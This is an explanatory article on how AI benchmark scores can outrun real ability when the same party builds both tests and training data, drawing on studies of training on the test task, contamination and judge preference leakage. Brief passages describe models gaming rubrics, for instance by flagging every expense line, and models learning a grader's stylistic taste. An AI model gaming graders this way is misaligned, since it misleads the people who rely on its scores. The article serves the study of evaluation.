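# When the same party sets the test and supplies the training data: how AI benchmark scores come apart from ability

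## What does it mean to control both the test and the training data?

AI developers report most of their progress as scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), a critique of current testing, defines the term similarly, as one or more datasets paired with a metric, and notes that the datasets sometimes include training material as well as the test. Early benchmarks for language models were mostly banks of questions with known answers. Many newer ones consist of office work or programming jobs that a model carries out with software tools. Creating them involves inventing the jobs, building the software and hiring professionals who can say what a good result looks like. The companies that do this for tests often do it for training too. A company that does both can raise a model's scores faster than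 its ability, even without intending to.

A language model computes its output using billions of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. The training signal is the information used in training to indicate which outputs are better. It can consist of example answers, people's preferences between two answers, or numerical rewards. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. For a software repair, a program can run the repaired code and check whether it works. A legal memo can't be checked this way, so experts write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, and often a second language model, called a judge model, applies it.

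An RL environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and graders, where developers train a model by reinforcement learning or test it. Barber and Denain described the trade in these environments for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. Their examples include a copy of the Airbnb website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel, where it has to build a pivot table. Some environments are far more elaborate. For one of them, the data company Turing invented a pillow manufacturer, Cirrus Sleep, whose staff have salaries and personal lives, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*.

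### One exercise, two uses

Take an invented task. A model receives eleven receipts from a business trip, the company's travel policy and an empty spreadsheet, with instructions to prepare the expense claim. An accountant has written a rubric with four criteria of equal weight:

- The total is correct to the cent.
- Every receipt is in the right category.
- The claim flags the hotel night that exceeds the policy's limit.
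- The cover note names the manager who has to approve the claim.

The model gets everything right except the manager's name, so it meets three of the four criteria. That is 75% as a test score and 0.75 as a reward.

Testing and training use the score differently. In a test, the organiser averages the 75% with the scores on other tasks and publishes the result, and the model's weights don't change. In training, the model typically makes several attempts at the same claim and the algorithm compares them. Suppose four attempts earn 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75. Their mean is 0.50, so the best attempt is 0.25 above it and the worst 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the steps of the best attempt more likely and those of the worst less likely. If all four had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from the comparison. This is why, as Barber and Denain found, buyers want training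 tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Benchmarks need tasks of similar difficulty, because a task that every model solves, or that none does, doesn't help rank them.

People who sell environments say openly that evaluation and training use the same kind of material. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect describes an evaluation as simply an environment that people use for measuring rather than training. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, one of the largest sellers of training data, told TIME in 2025 that "it's ultimately the same data type for both evaluation and training." Foody has a commercial interest in the point, but the expense claim supports it.

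If the same tasks can serve as test or training data, a task works as a test only while nobody trains on it. The usual precaution is a holdout set, a group of test tasks that the organiser keeps from everyone who trains the models being tested. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) reports that Mercor keeps 400 cases closed for APEX, its benchmark of professional work, and has released 100 separate ones for developers to work with. Secrecy guards against contamination, the presence of a benchmark's own questions or answers in a model's training data. It does much less against training on the test task, which means training on material of the same kind without the actual questions. For example, a model can practise on five thousand other expense claims without ever seeing the eleven receipts in the test.

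Evaluation results also filter back into the model by a slower route. Brown concedes in the same interview that developers let this happen, because they measure, change something and measure again. This is called hillclimbing, which means changing a model repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise a chosen score. Brown regards reinforcement learning as the same loop, automated and run at scale.

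Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The accountant's third criterion is easy to game, because a model that flags every line of every claim will always flag the expensive hotel night, and a careless grader will give it the point.

### Four forms of coupling

Coupling here means that one party controls both the evaluation and the training signal of the models being evaluated. It takes four main forms, which differ in how the parties divide control.

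**A developer writes its own tests and rewards.** OpenAI, for instance, publishes GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and uses it to score the models it trains. Such a developer chooses the tasks, designs the graders, sets the rewards and decides which scores the public sees. Only its own internal rules separate the people who write the test from the people who write the training tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had lately moved substantially more of this work in-house. This saves them the seller's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. In some fields, such as AI research, they also know the work better than any supplier. The coding company Cursor went further and used its own product as the environment for training a model.

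**A data seller publishes a benchmark.** A data seller is a company that sells AI developers training tasks, expert answers, human judgments or RL environments. Mercor is the clearest example. Its web page *Frontier data for frontier AI* offers training data and environments alongside the APEX leaderboards. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*), so it ranks its own clients' models. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* lists 2,620 tasks under the name of its own benchmark, APEX-Agents, which developers can license for training. It also lists sets under the names of other organisations' benchmarks, including GDPval. The seller controls the test tasks, the rubrics, the pool of experts and the ranking, while the developer decides whether to buy and how to train. The training material can closely resemble the test even if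 the seller shares no test questions.

**A developer pays for an outside benchmark and gets access to it.** *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and promised only verbally not to train on it. Here the outside group writes the problems and the scoring rule. The developer controls the money and, once it has a copy of the benchmark, decides who in the company may use it and for what. The developer has less control over the test than in the first two forms, but outsiders have little way to check whether it keeps a promise not to train on the problems.

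Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, has shared some of its conversations and votes with the developers whose models it ranks. Visitors supply both the questions and the judgments, while the operator controls the ranking formula and decides how much data each developer receives. Developers can then train on the preferences of the visitors whose votes will rank their next model.

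### The market for RL environments

Most of this trade happens under confidential contracts, and interviews are one of the few ways to learn about it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, newer AI labs and leading developers, half of them in calls and half in writing. They found four kinds of environment builder. Specialised startups build only environments. Older data sellers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. Developers have their own teams to build them. Software companies also seem to help build environments around their own products, though Barber and Denain infer this from announced partnerships, such as one between Anthropic and the biology software company Benchling, and do not know the terms.

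Labs use an environment to train models by reinforcement learning, to benchmark them, or to record successful attempts and train a model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning is the main use. An employee of one startup estimated that there are perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for it as for benchmarks.

That estimate is one person's impression of one company's orders, and it counts requests rather than money or tasks. It also doesn't cover how customers use what they order. Another founder said it would be hard to know how much buyers use environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing examples for models to imitate. A seller that knows so little about its customers' training presumably wouldn't notice if an environment ordered for a benchmark was later used for training.

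Newer figures show fast growth in training work. At Scale AI, another large data seller, more than half of the training work involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier, a product head told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, according to a financial document reported by The Information and cited by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By November, Foody claimed gross monthly sales of $250 million, NDTV reports in *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. None of these figures separates benchmark work from training work. If the startup employee's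 ratio is even roughly right for the bigger sellers, they earn most of their money from training work, and public leaderboards are a small part of their business, though seen by many more people.

Evaluation results also shape what data the sellers make next. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), a commentary that argues for banning sales to Chinese developers, describes how labs run experiments, find what a model still cannot do and return to the supplier for data to fill the gap. Mercor offers its strategic customers continuing evaluations, analysis of failures and further training as a single service. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, presents it as an advantage that AI labs and ordinary companies draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that Mercor applies what it learns from one group to the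 other. Smaller firms also combine testing and training. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million for environments that both train and test AI agents, some of it from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*.

The market is also concentrated, with four American companies holding more than 75% of it, according to an industry count that Dagher cites. Sellers can license one environment to several labs at once. Two founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed estimated that exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* cites reports that Chinese labs buy exactly the products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, because they then know the data is good. One accountant's idea of a proper expense claim can therefore shape several competing models. When those models' scores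 rise together on a test of expense claims, the cause may be a common supplier, so the rise isn't necessarily independent confirmation of progress.

### A structure and an act

Coupling is an arrangement of roles, so it remains in place even when everyone involved is honest and every holdout set stays secret. This distinguishes it from cheating, in which somebody knowingly obtains the test questions, or trains on them after promising not to, and could stop. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), Huxiu's report on the boom in Chinese data sellers, includes unconfirmed accounts of such cheating, in which companies buy test questions to climb leaderboards.

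An evaluator's results may become less informative if it depends on revenue from the companies it evaluates. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates the dealings between evaluators and AI companies, calls this risk "evaluator capture." Even an auditor that sells only audits can be captured. Coupling the test with the training data adds a second risk, because the evaluator's data also goes into the models. An evaluator that sells training data and gets 91% of its revenue from model developers is exposed to both.

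*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French language models, describes how its developers faced such incentives. They had to decide whether to remove benchmark material from their training data, and could not tell whether this was in their interest, because they would then have to compare their models with rivals whose makers had not done the same. The paper concludes that developers' willingness to use contaminated data matters less than whether the research community rewards it. Contamination is narrower than coupling, but the same reasoning applies. A data seller that builds realistic accounting tasks for both training and a benchmark will produce two similar sets of tasks, even if nobody decides to make them similar.

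There are also good reasons for the overlap. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the people best at making training tasks are probably those who have created benchmarks that others use. Such people are scarce, so a rule against working on both would lower the quality of the tests, the training, or both.

Suppose a model's score on a seller's expense-claim benchmark rises from 60% to 80% after the developer buys that seller's training tasks. The model may have become better at accounts, which is what the developer paid for and what training on realistic claims ought to achieve. Or it may have learned the habits of this seller's claims and this accountant's rubric, and be no better at handling a real company's receipts. The product head at Scale AI said that skills from reinforcement learning carry over to unfamiliar tasks only to some extent, so either explanation is possible. The test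 itself may also have changed, if the seller has filled it with tasks that are easy to produce. This is benchmark drift, the gradual shift of a benchmark's content away from the ability it is named after. Readers can't tell from the published score alone which of these happened.

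## How can scores outrun ability when no test question has leaked?

A model can improve more on a benchmark than in real use even if nobody who trained it has seen a test question. A benchmark score is an average over different kinds of task, and the benchmark may contain them in different proportions from the work people want done. If training concentrates on the kinds that are more common in the benchmark than in that work, the score rises faster than the model's usefulness.

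### Three distributions of tasks

A distribution here is a list of task types with the share that each one takes up. The training distribution describes what the model practises on, the benchmark distribution what the test samples, and the use distribution what users need. Let b be the share of a task type in the benchmark, u its share in real use, and a the model's accuracy on it. Then, summing over all types,

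benchmark score = Σ b × a

usefulness = Σ u × a

The training shares appear in neither formula. They matter because they affect the accuracies, since a model usually improves most on what it practises most. If training adds g points of accuracy on a type, the benchmark score rises by Σ b × g and usefulness by Σ u × g. The difference between the two gains is

gap = Σ (b − u) × g

The gap is large when the biggest gains fall on types that the benchmark over-represents.

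Coupling makes this likely because it brings the training shares closer to the benchmark shares. A seller that makes both sets of tasks will tend to give them the same mix, and developers bring the shares closer still when they order training data to fix the failures a benchmark reveals. Both can happen without anyone finding out which tasks users do.

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model scoring by the same kind of average as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on all tasks, weighted by how much they matter to society, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants a high score. Truong, Wang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks that omits some, there are always cases in which the highest-scoring model is less useful than one the developer could have built. The result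 holds even with perfect protection against contamination.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an office uses a model for three types of work. Type A is expense claims with complete receipts, type B is claims with missing or contradictory receipts, and type C is staff questions about cases the travel policy doesn't cover. They make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the office's work. A data seller finds type A the easiest to produce and grade, so A, B and C make up 70%, 20% and 10% of both its benchmark and its training set.

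The model starts at 40% on every type, so its benchmark score and its usefulness are both 40. After training it reaches 80% on A, 50% on B and 42% on C. The benchmark score is now

0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 42 = 70.2

while usefulness is

0.2 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 42 = 52.8

The benchmark score has risen by 30.2 points and usefulness by 12.8. The 17.4-point difference is about 58% of the benchmark gain. This gap arose even though no test question leaked and the model really is twice as good at type A.

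Changing the numbers shows when the gap closes:

| Benchmark mix (A/B/C) | Accuracy after training (A/B/C) | Benchmark gain | Gain in use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 | 80/50/42 | 30.2 | 12.8 | 17.4 |
| 45/30/25 | 80/50/42 | 21.5 | 12.8 | 8.7 |
| 20/40/40 | 80/50/42 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 70/20/10 | 52/52/52 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 70/20/10 | 50/58/58 | 12.4 | 16.4 | −4.0 |

Moving the benchmark halfway towards the office's real mix halves the gap, and matching the mix removes it, however uneven the training was. The gap also disappears if practice on one type helps just as much with all the others, as in the fourth row. In the last row, the developer has ignored the seller's training set and trained mostly on types B and C, so the benchmark, though as unrepresentative as before, understates the improvement. An unrepresentative benchmark overstates improvement only when the training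 favours the same types, which tends to happen when one party sets the test and supplies the training data.

Narrow training can also make a model worse at the types of problem it doesn't cover. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment that grouped 44,785 problems by meaning and trained models on the 2,000 nearest the centre of one group. The models improved on similar problems, but they improved less on more distant ones and got significantly worse at the most distant. If accuracy on type C fell to 30% in the office example, the benchmark score would still be 69.0, but usefulness would drop to 48.0.

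### Four causes of inflated scores

The office example isolates one cause, training on the test task. Three others can also raise a score above ability, and a private test set helps with some of the four more than others.

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, is the best-known way for scores to outrun ability. *Gaperon* measured its effect by continuing to train models on a mix that included benchmark test sets. This raised the models' scores from mediocre to competitive and moderately damaged the quality of their writing. The paper also found that contamination can happen unintentionally, because the automatic filters developers use to pick high-quality web text tend to rate leaked benchmark questions very highly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, because specialists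 write the hard ones in controlled settings and circulate them less. A private test set stops contamination as long as it stays private. When a data seller runs the benchmark, that depends on the seller's staff keeping the questions from colleagues who make training data.

Developers can train a model on the kind of task a test uses without seeing any of its questions, so neither a private test set nor the usual contamination checks prevent it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, searching for identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks. If a test uses expense claims, newly written claims could pass such a check and still prepare a model for those in the test. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) uses its title phrase for the result, which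 is gains on targeted tests without proportional gains elsewhere. In one of its examples, a model trained mostly on documents and templates scores well on reading scanned pages and poorly on broader reasoning.

Shared judging taste arises when the same judge model, or the same author's rubrics, scores both the training attempts and the test. The model being trained can then learn what this grader rewards, such as longer answers, and earn points that another grader wouldn't give. Hiding the test questions doesn't prevent this, and the contamination check just described wouldn't detect it, because it doesn't compare scoring criteria.

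A model's test score depends partly on luck. A developer that tests fifty versions of a model and releases the top scorer has probably picked a lucky one, so the score will tend to exceed the model's ability. A private test set prevents this only if the developer can use it just once. A developer that can keep submitting versions and seeing their scores can still pick a lucky one, even if the questions stay secret.

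So secrecy reliably stops only the first of these causes. According to Truong and colleagues, though, it can also weaken the incentive to specialise, because a developer that can't predict which types of task a private test will contain does best to train broadly. This protection wears off as the developer sees more of the tests. In their model, the upper limit on the harm grows in proportion to m/(m + N), where m is the number of test tasks the developer has seen and N is the number of tasks that exist. With 1,000 tasks in existence and 20 revealed in each round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. A developer that buys training tasks from the benchmark's own publisher doesn't have to wait that long, because those tasks already resemble the test.

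### How much of the progress was practice?

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training on the test task distorts real comparisons. The paper also introduced the term. The models it studied are now old, but its experiments separate the effect from contamination unusually well.

The researchers tested 56 base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have had no further training as chatbots. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion weights. The two benchmarks were MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The researchers divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to mention in their technical reports practices such as adding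 question-and-answer material to pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. Most developers didn't publish their training data, so the researchers couldn't count the practice questions in it.

Newer models may also score higher because their developers used more computing power. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

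Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the level of computing power below which models only guess, r is the score from guessing, and α is the benefit of extra computing power. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Then they trained all 56 models on the same data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models' lead over the older ones was within half a point of zero on both benchmarks and not statistically significant. The older models had improved a great deal, with some that had been guessing making double-digit gains, while the newer models had improved little, as we would expect if they had already been trained on similar questions.

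Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers used only older models and gave practice to a copy of each. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. After both groups received further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by which answer text a model rates as most probable. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by only 0.1 and 1.2 points. When the researchers listed all the options and asked the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When they switched MMLU from multiple choice to the other format, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. The content of the questions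 didn't change, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests but showed little sign of knowing more.

Without the correction, leaderboard readers would have badly overestimated progress. The researchers compared the best scores at each level of computing power before and after November 2023. Once all the models had been trained for the test tasks, the improvement shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking.

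Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested models on benchmarks thought to be free of contamination. In 2024 Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks on its public leaderboard, partly because of contamination. It considered three of the new ones uncontaminated: GPQA, because access to its questions is restricted, and MuSR and MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because they were so recent. Newer models still led by 1.4 points on GPQA and 1.5 on MuSR, but equal practice cut both leads to 0.2 points or less. Practice reduced the lead less on MMLU Pro, from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and on a set of difficult maths problems, from 1.6 to 1.3. The practice material may have been a poor match, since MMLU Pro offers ten answers to each question and most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four answers, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to a statistically insignificant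 1.6.

The newer models' lead may still reflect some real ability. Training on 600,000 maths problems may well teach a model some maths, in which case the older models caught up by learning something useful. It is hard to argue that the MMLU lead reflected real ability, because it almost vanished when the format changed. GSM8K had no comparable check, so its 19 points could reflect both exam technique and real skill.

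Coupled benchmarks pose a further difficulty because the correction requires practice material. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that training on proprietary task data could be hard to correct for. A data seller's training set is proprietary, so an outside evaluator who wanted to give every model the same preparation would have to buy the set from the company whose benchmark is in question.

### Confirmation and limits since 2025

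In a larger follow-up from the same group, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained 61 models on practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on that benchmark. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the practice and 88% after it. Much of the apparent difference in what models are good at therefore seems to have come from unequal preparation. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing a model without this practice is still useful to someone who plans to deploy it that way.

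Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning can also raise benchmark scores more than it raises ability. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, examined several models that other teams had made by further training the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the published results, these models beat the base model by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained all the models, including the base model, in two steps. They first trained each model on a single solved problem, from which it could learn the expected format. They then trained it on the test questions without the answers, rewarding it whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. After this training, the average lead almost disappeared.

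Practising on the test questions can look like cheating, so Wang and Heckel repeated the procedure with only half of them. The models did almost equally well on the other half. But one family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead of the base model after the preparation. Its developers had trained it on a stronger model's solutions, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this kind of training can add lasting reasoning ability. Familiarity accounted for most of the gain in their comparison, with at least one exception, so you can't tell from the size of a score gain how much of it is familiarity.

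Both of these studies removed differences in preparation after the fact. An Apple experiment, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), created them on purpose and comes closest to a direct test of the three-distribution model. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard benchmarks and trained a model on the top tenth of the text. They trained a second model on text chosen by an established quality filter. The targeted model averaged 66.5 on the ten benchmarks, against 64.8 for the second model, but on 39 other benchmarks it averaged 44.2, against 46.3. Leakage can't explain the targeted model's advantage, because removing text that overlapped with the tests changed the average by only 0.2 points in smaller runs.

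The ten benchmarks seem fairly broad, covering general knowledge, common sense and language understanding, but they were narrow enough for the model to gain on them and fall behind elsewhere. However, the 39 others are benchmarks too, and nobody measured whether either model was more useful to its users. *Gaperon* hints at the reverse pattern. Its developers chose training text for good writing rather than similarity to tests. A judge model rated the resulting models' prose above their rivals', but most rivals of similar size beat them on benchmarks.

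In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested models whose makers had trained them for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model fixes reported faults in real software projects. Nearly half the tasks in its most used version come from one project, the web framework Django, so the researchers made three new kinds of task from Django's code: writing a missing function, completing a half-written one and repairing a broken one. A model that had become better at working on Django should have improved at these too, but the models showed little or no improvement on them or on a separate set of algorithm puzzles.

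This is weaker evidence about leading models than it may seem, because the models tested were small, with at most 32 billion weights, and worked without the software tools that their SWE-bench training had taught them to use. They therefore could not use some of what they had learned. Shibaev and colleagues say that the large general-purpose models have clearly improved at many kinds of coding. They also regard gains across a broad range of benchmarks as stronger evidence of ability than a gain on SWE-bench alone.

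### When is training towards the test just learning?

A developer could reply that this is legitimate, since apprentices also practise the jobs they will have to do, and their later competence is considered real. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have some sympathy with this view and say that training on the test task is not malpractice. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban the practice, and it became a normal part of athletes' preparation.

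The reply is right about many cases. Wang and Heckel also tested models on a benchmark of clinical decisions, in which a model works out a diagnosis from a patient's history, examination and test results. Models did poorly at first because they didn't know the procedure, but after practice their accuracy was comparable to human doctors'. A hospital planning to use a model this way would want the practised version, and the higher score would describe that version better.

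But the Olympic comparison leaves something out. The runners were in Mexico City to win that race, whereas a benchmark stands in for other work. The defence holds if the benchmark samples task types in roughly the proportions in which users need them, or if training improves all the types that users need by about the same amount. In either case the gap in the formula is zero. (It can also be zero because errors happen to cancel out, but nobody can count on that.)

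A second requirement, implicit in the formula, is that accuracy on a type means the same thing in the test as at work. If every receipt in the benchmark is a clean scan and the office works from photographs of crumpled receipts, then type A is two types, and the benchmark contains only one. The grader also has to reward what a user would accept. A seller could copy the office's mix of work exactly and still fail this requirement if its rubric gives credit for a cover note that the office's accountant would send back.

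The Apple experiment gives some idea of how broad the training has to be. When the researchers chose training text by its similarity to the 39 varied benchmarks, the model scored 65.0 on the ten standard benchmarks, which they hadn't targeted. That was slightly above the 64.8 from the quality filter but below the 66.5 from targeting the ten directly. Increasing the targets from one benchmark to five did not improve scores on untargeted tasks, which began to rise only as the researchers added more benchmarks. Training towards tests can evidently produce general ability, but a developer that buys one seller's tasks to prepare for the same seller's benchmark is at the narrow end of the range the experiment covered.

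Whether the defence holds also depends on the user's mix of work. The trained model from the office example scores 70.2 on the benchmark. For a travel agency whose work is 60% type A, 20% type B and 20% type C, the model's usefulness is 66.4, and the agency could fairly say that the seller's training taught the model its job. For a legal department whose work is 5% type A, 15% type B and 80% type C, the figure is 45.1, only about five points higher than before the training.

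## What happens when training and testing share the same judges?

A model can pick up a grader's personal taste from several kinds of training material. Suppose the accountant who wrote the rubric for the expense claims likes cover notes that open with the total and list every exception in bullet points. The travel policy doesn't require this, and many managers would rather read two plain sentences. If the accountant writes example claims for training, the model imitates the bullet points along with the arithmetic. If the accountant only chooses the better of two claims, or writes the rubric that a judge model applies, claims with bullet points win more often, so training makes them more common.

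Later the accountant marks a test containing only new claims. The trained model gets credit for both its correct totals and its layout. Another model that handles receipts just as well but writes plain sentences scores lower. The difference in scores is misleading unless the models' users also like bullet points.

### Two simulated data sellers

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) tried to measure this effect. They had in mind companies such as Scale AI, which sells training data and also ranks models. Their experiment assumes these companies act in good faith and keep test material out of the data they sell, so the only overlap is the annotators, who both write the training answers and judge the test.

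Bansal and Maini used OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of one company's annotators and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of another's. The two models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena at the time, which the researchers took to mean that the two teams of annotators were about equally competent. Each model answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Claude's. Both copies answered 805 queries from AlpacaEval, a public test set, and GPT-4o and Claude each picked the better answer to every query.

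| Judge | Votes for GPT-4o's trainee | Votes for Claude's trainee | Simulated Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 7 points for its own trainee |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 81 points for its own trainee |

Each judge's votes add up to 803, so two queries are missing from the counts. Under Elo, a chess rating system that converts wins and losses into points, each trainee's rating differed by 44 points depending on the judge. Bansal and Maini point out that people in the industry celebrate leads of 5 to 20 points on Chatbot Arena.

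### Which judge was biased?

Bansal and Maini calculate a self-bias percentage for each judge. They take the votes that a trainee received from its own teacher, subtract the votes it received from the other judge, and divide by the sum of the two:

GPT-4o: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 93 / 721 = 12.90%

Claude: (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 93 / 885 = 10.51%

Both percentages come from the same 93-vote difference, so GPT-4o's higher percentage doesn't show that it is the more biased judge. Each judge cast 803 votes, and any vote that one trainee loses goes to the other, so the two differences must be equal. GPT-4o's percentage is higher only because its trainee won fewer votes overall, which makes the denominator smaller.

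The experiment did find an interaction between judge and trainee. GPT-4o's trainee won 50.7% of the votes when GPT-4o judged and 39.1% when Claude did, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because random variation over this many queries would usually produce a gap of about 20 votes or fewer.

An interaction can't tell us which judge is biased. For that we would have to know how often each trainee's answer really was better, and the experiment had no independent measure of this. Here is what the votes would imply for four possible values:

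| How often the answer of GPT-4o's trainee was really better | GPT-4o overrates its own trainee by | Claude overrates its own trainee by |
|---|---|---|
| 50.7% | 0 points | 11.6 points |
| 44.9% | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 39.1% | 11.6 points | 0 points |
| 30.0% | 20.7 points | −9.1 points |

The two biases add up to 11.6 points whatever the true figure is. If the true figure is 39.1%, Claude is a fair judge and its own trainee really is better. This is quite possible, because two models can be equally good chatbots without being equally good teachers. If the true figure is 30%, Claude scores its own trainee too low.

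In every row, a developer's model would win a share of the votes 11.6 percentage points higher on its supplier's leaderboard than on the competitor's. A developer choosing between the two sellers therefore wouldn't need to know how the bias divides.

A bigger difficulty is that no people took part. GPT-4o wrote all 10,000 of its answers in one recognisable style, whereas a data seller employs many annotators whose differing tastes partly cancel out. But the seller's written guidelines may make its annotators more alike, so the effect among human experts could be smaller or larger than the one between these models.

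### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect with more models. They named it preference leakage, meaning the inflation of a model's score when the model that generated its training data is related to the judge model. They distinguish three kinds of relationship: the generator and the judge are the same model; one descends from the other, through further training or by learning from its answers; or both belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

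In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 each generated training data and judged the results. Each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained two smaller base models on each set of answers. The judges then compared these student models in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

Their preference leakage score turns out to be the average of the two self-bias percentages that Bansal and Maini calculated, so the Mistral experiment would score 11.7%. If two students are equally good, a score of 20% means that each wins 60% of the comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. The scores, averaged over the two test sets, were:

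| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only differences between two judges, so the near-zero scores in the last row don't show that GPT-4o and LLaMA are unbiased. If they share the same biases, both could overrate both students and the score would still be about zero.

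Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between generator and judge, using Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was 23.6% when the generator and judge were the same model. It was still around 20% when the generator had itself learned from the judge's answers, so the judge's preference persisted through a second round of training. The score fell to 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as the generator, such as GPT-4 Turbo for models trained on GPT-4o's answers, and to 2.8% when the judge was a more distantly related model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

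The training method also affected the score. The 23.6% came from students that imitated the generator's answers. The score was 5.2% when students first learned from answers written by people and the generator only chose the better of two answers for further training. This suggests that a data seller passes on more of its annotators' taste by selling written answers than by selling judgments. But the experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, the main use of the environments that sellers now supply.

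Much of what the students inherited was surface style. When another model rewrote their answers to remove the style but keep the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had a similar effect. The judges did about as well as guessing at identifying their own students' answers, so a judge evidently doesn't need to recognise its student to favour it. A small classifier trained to identify the students picked the right one out of three 82% of the time. Leakage was weakest on mathematics, where answers are definite, and stronger on writing and programming.

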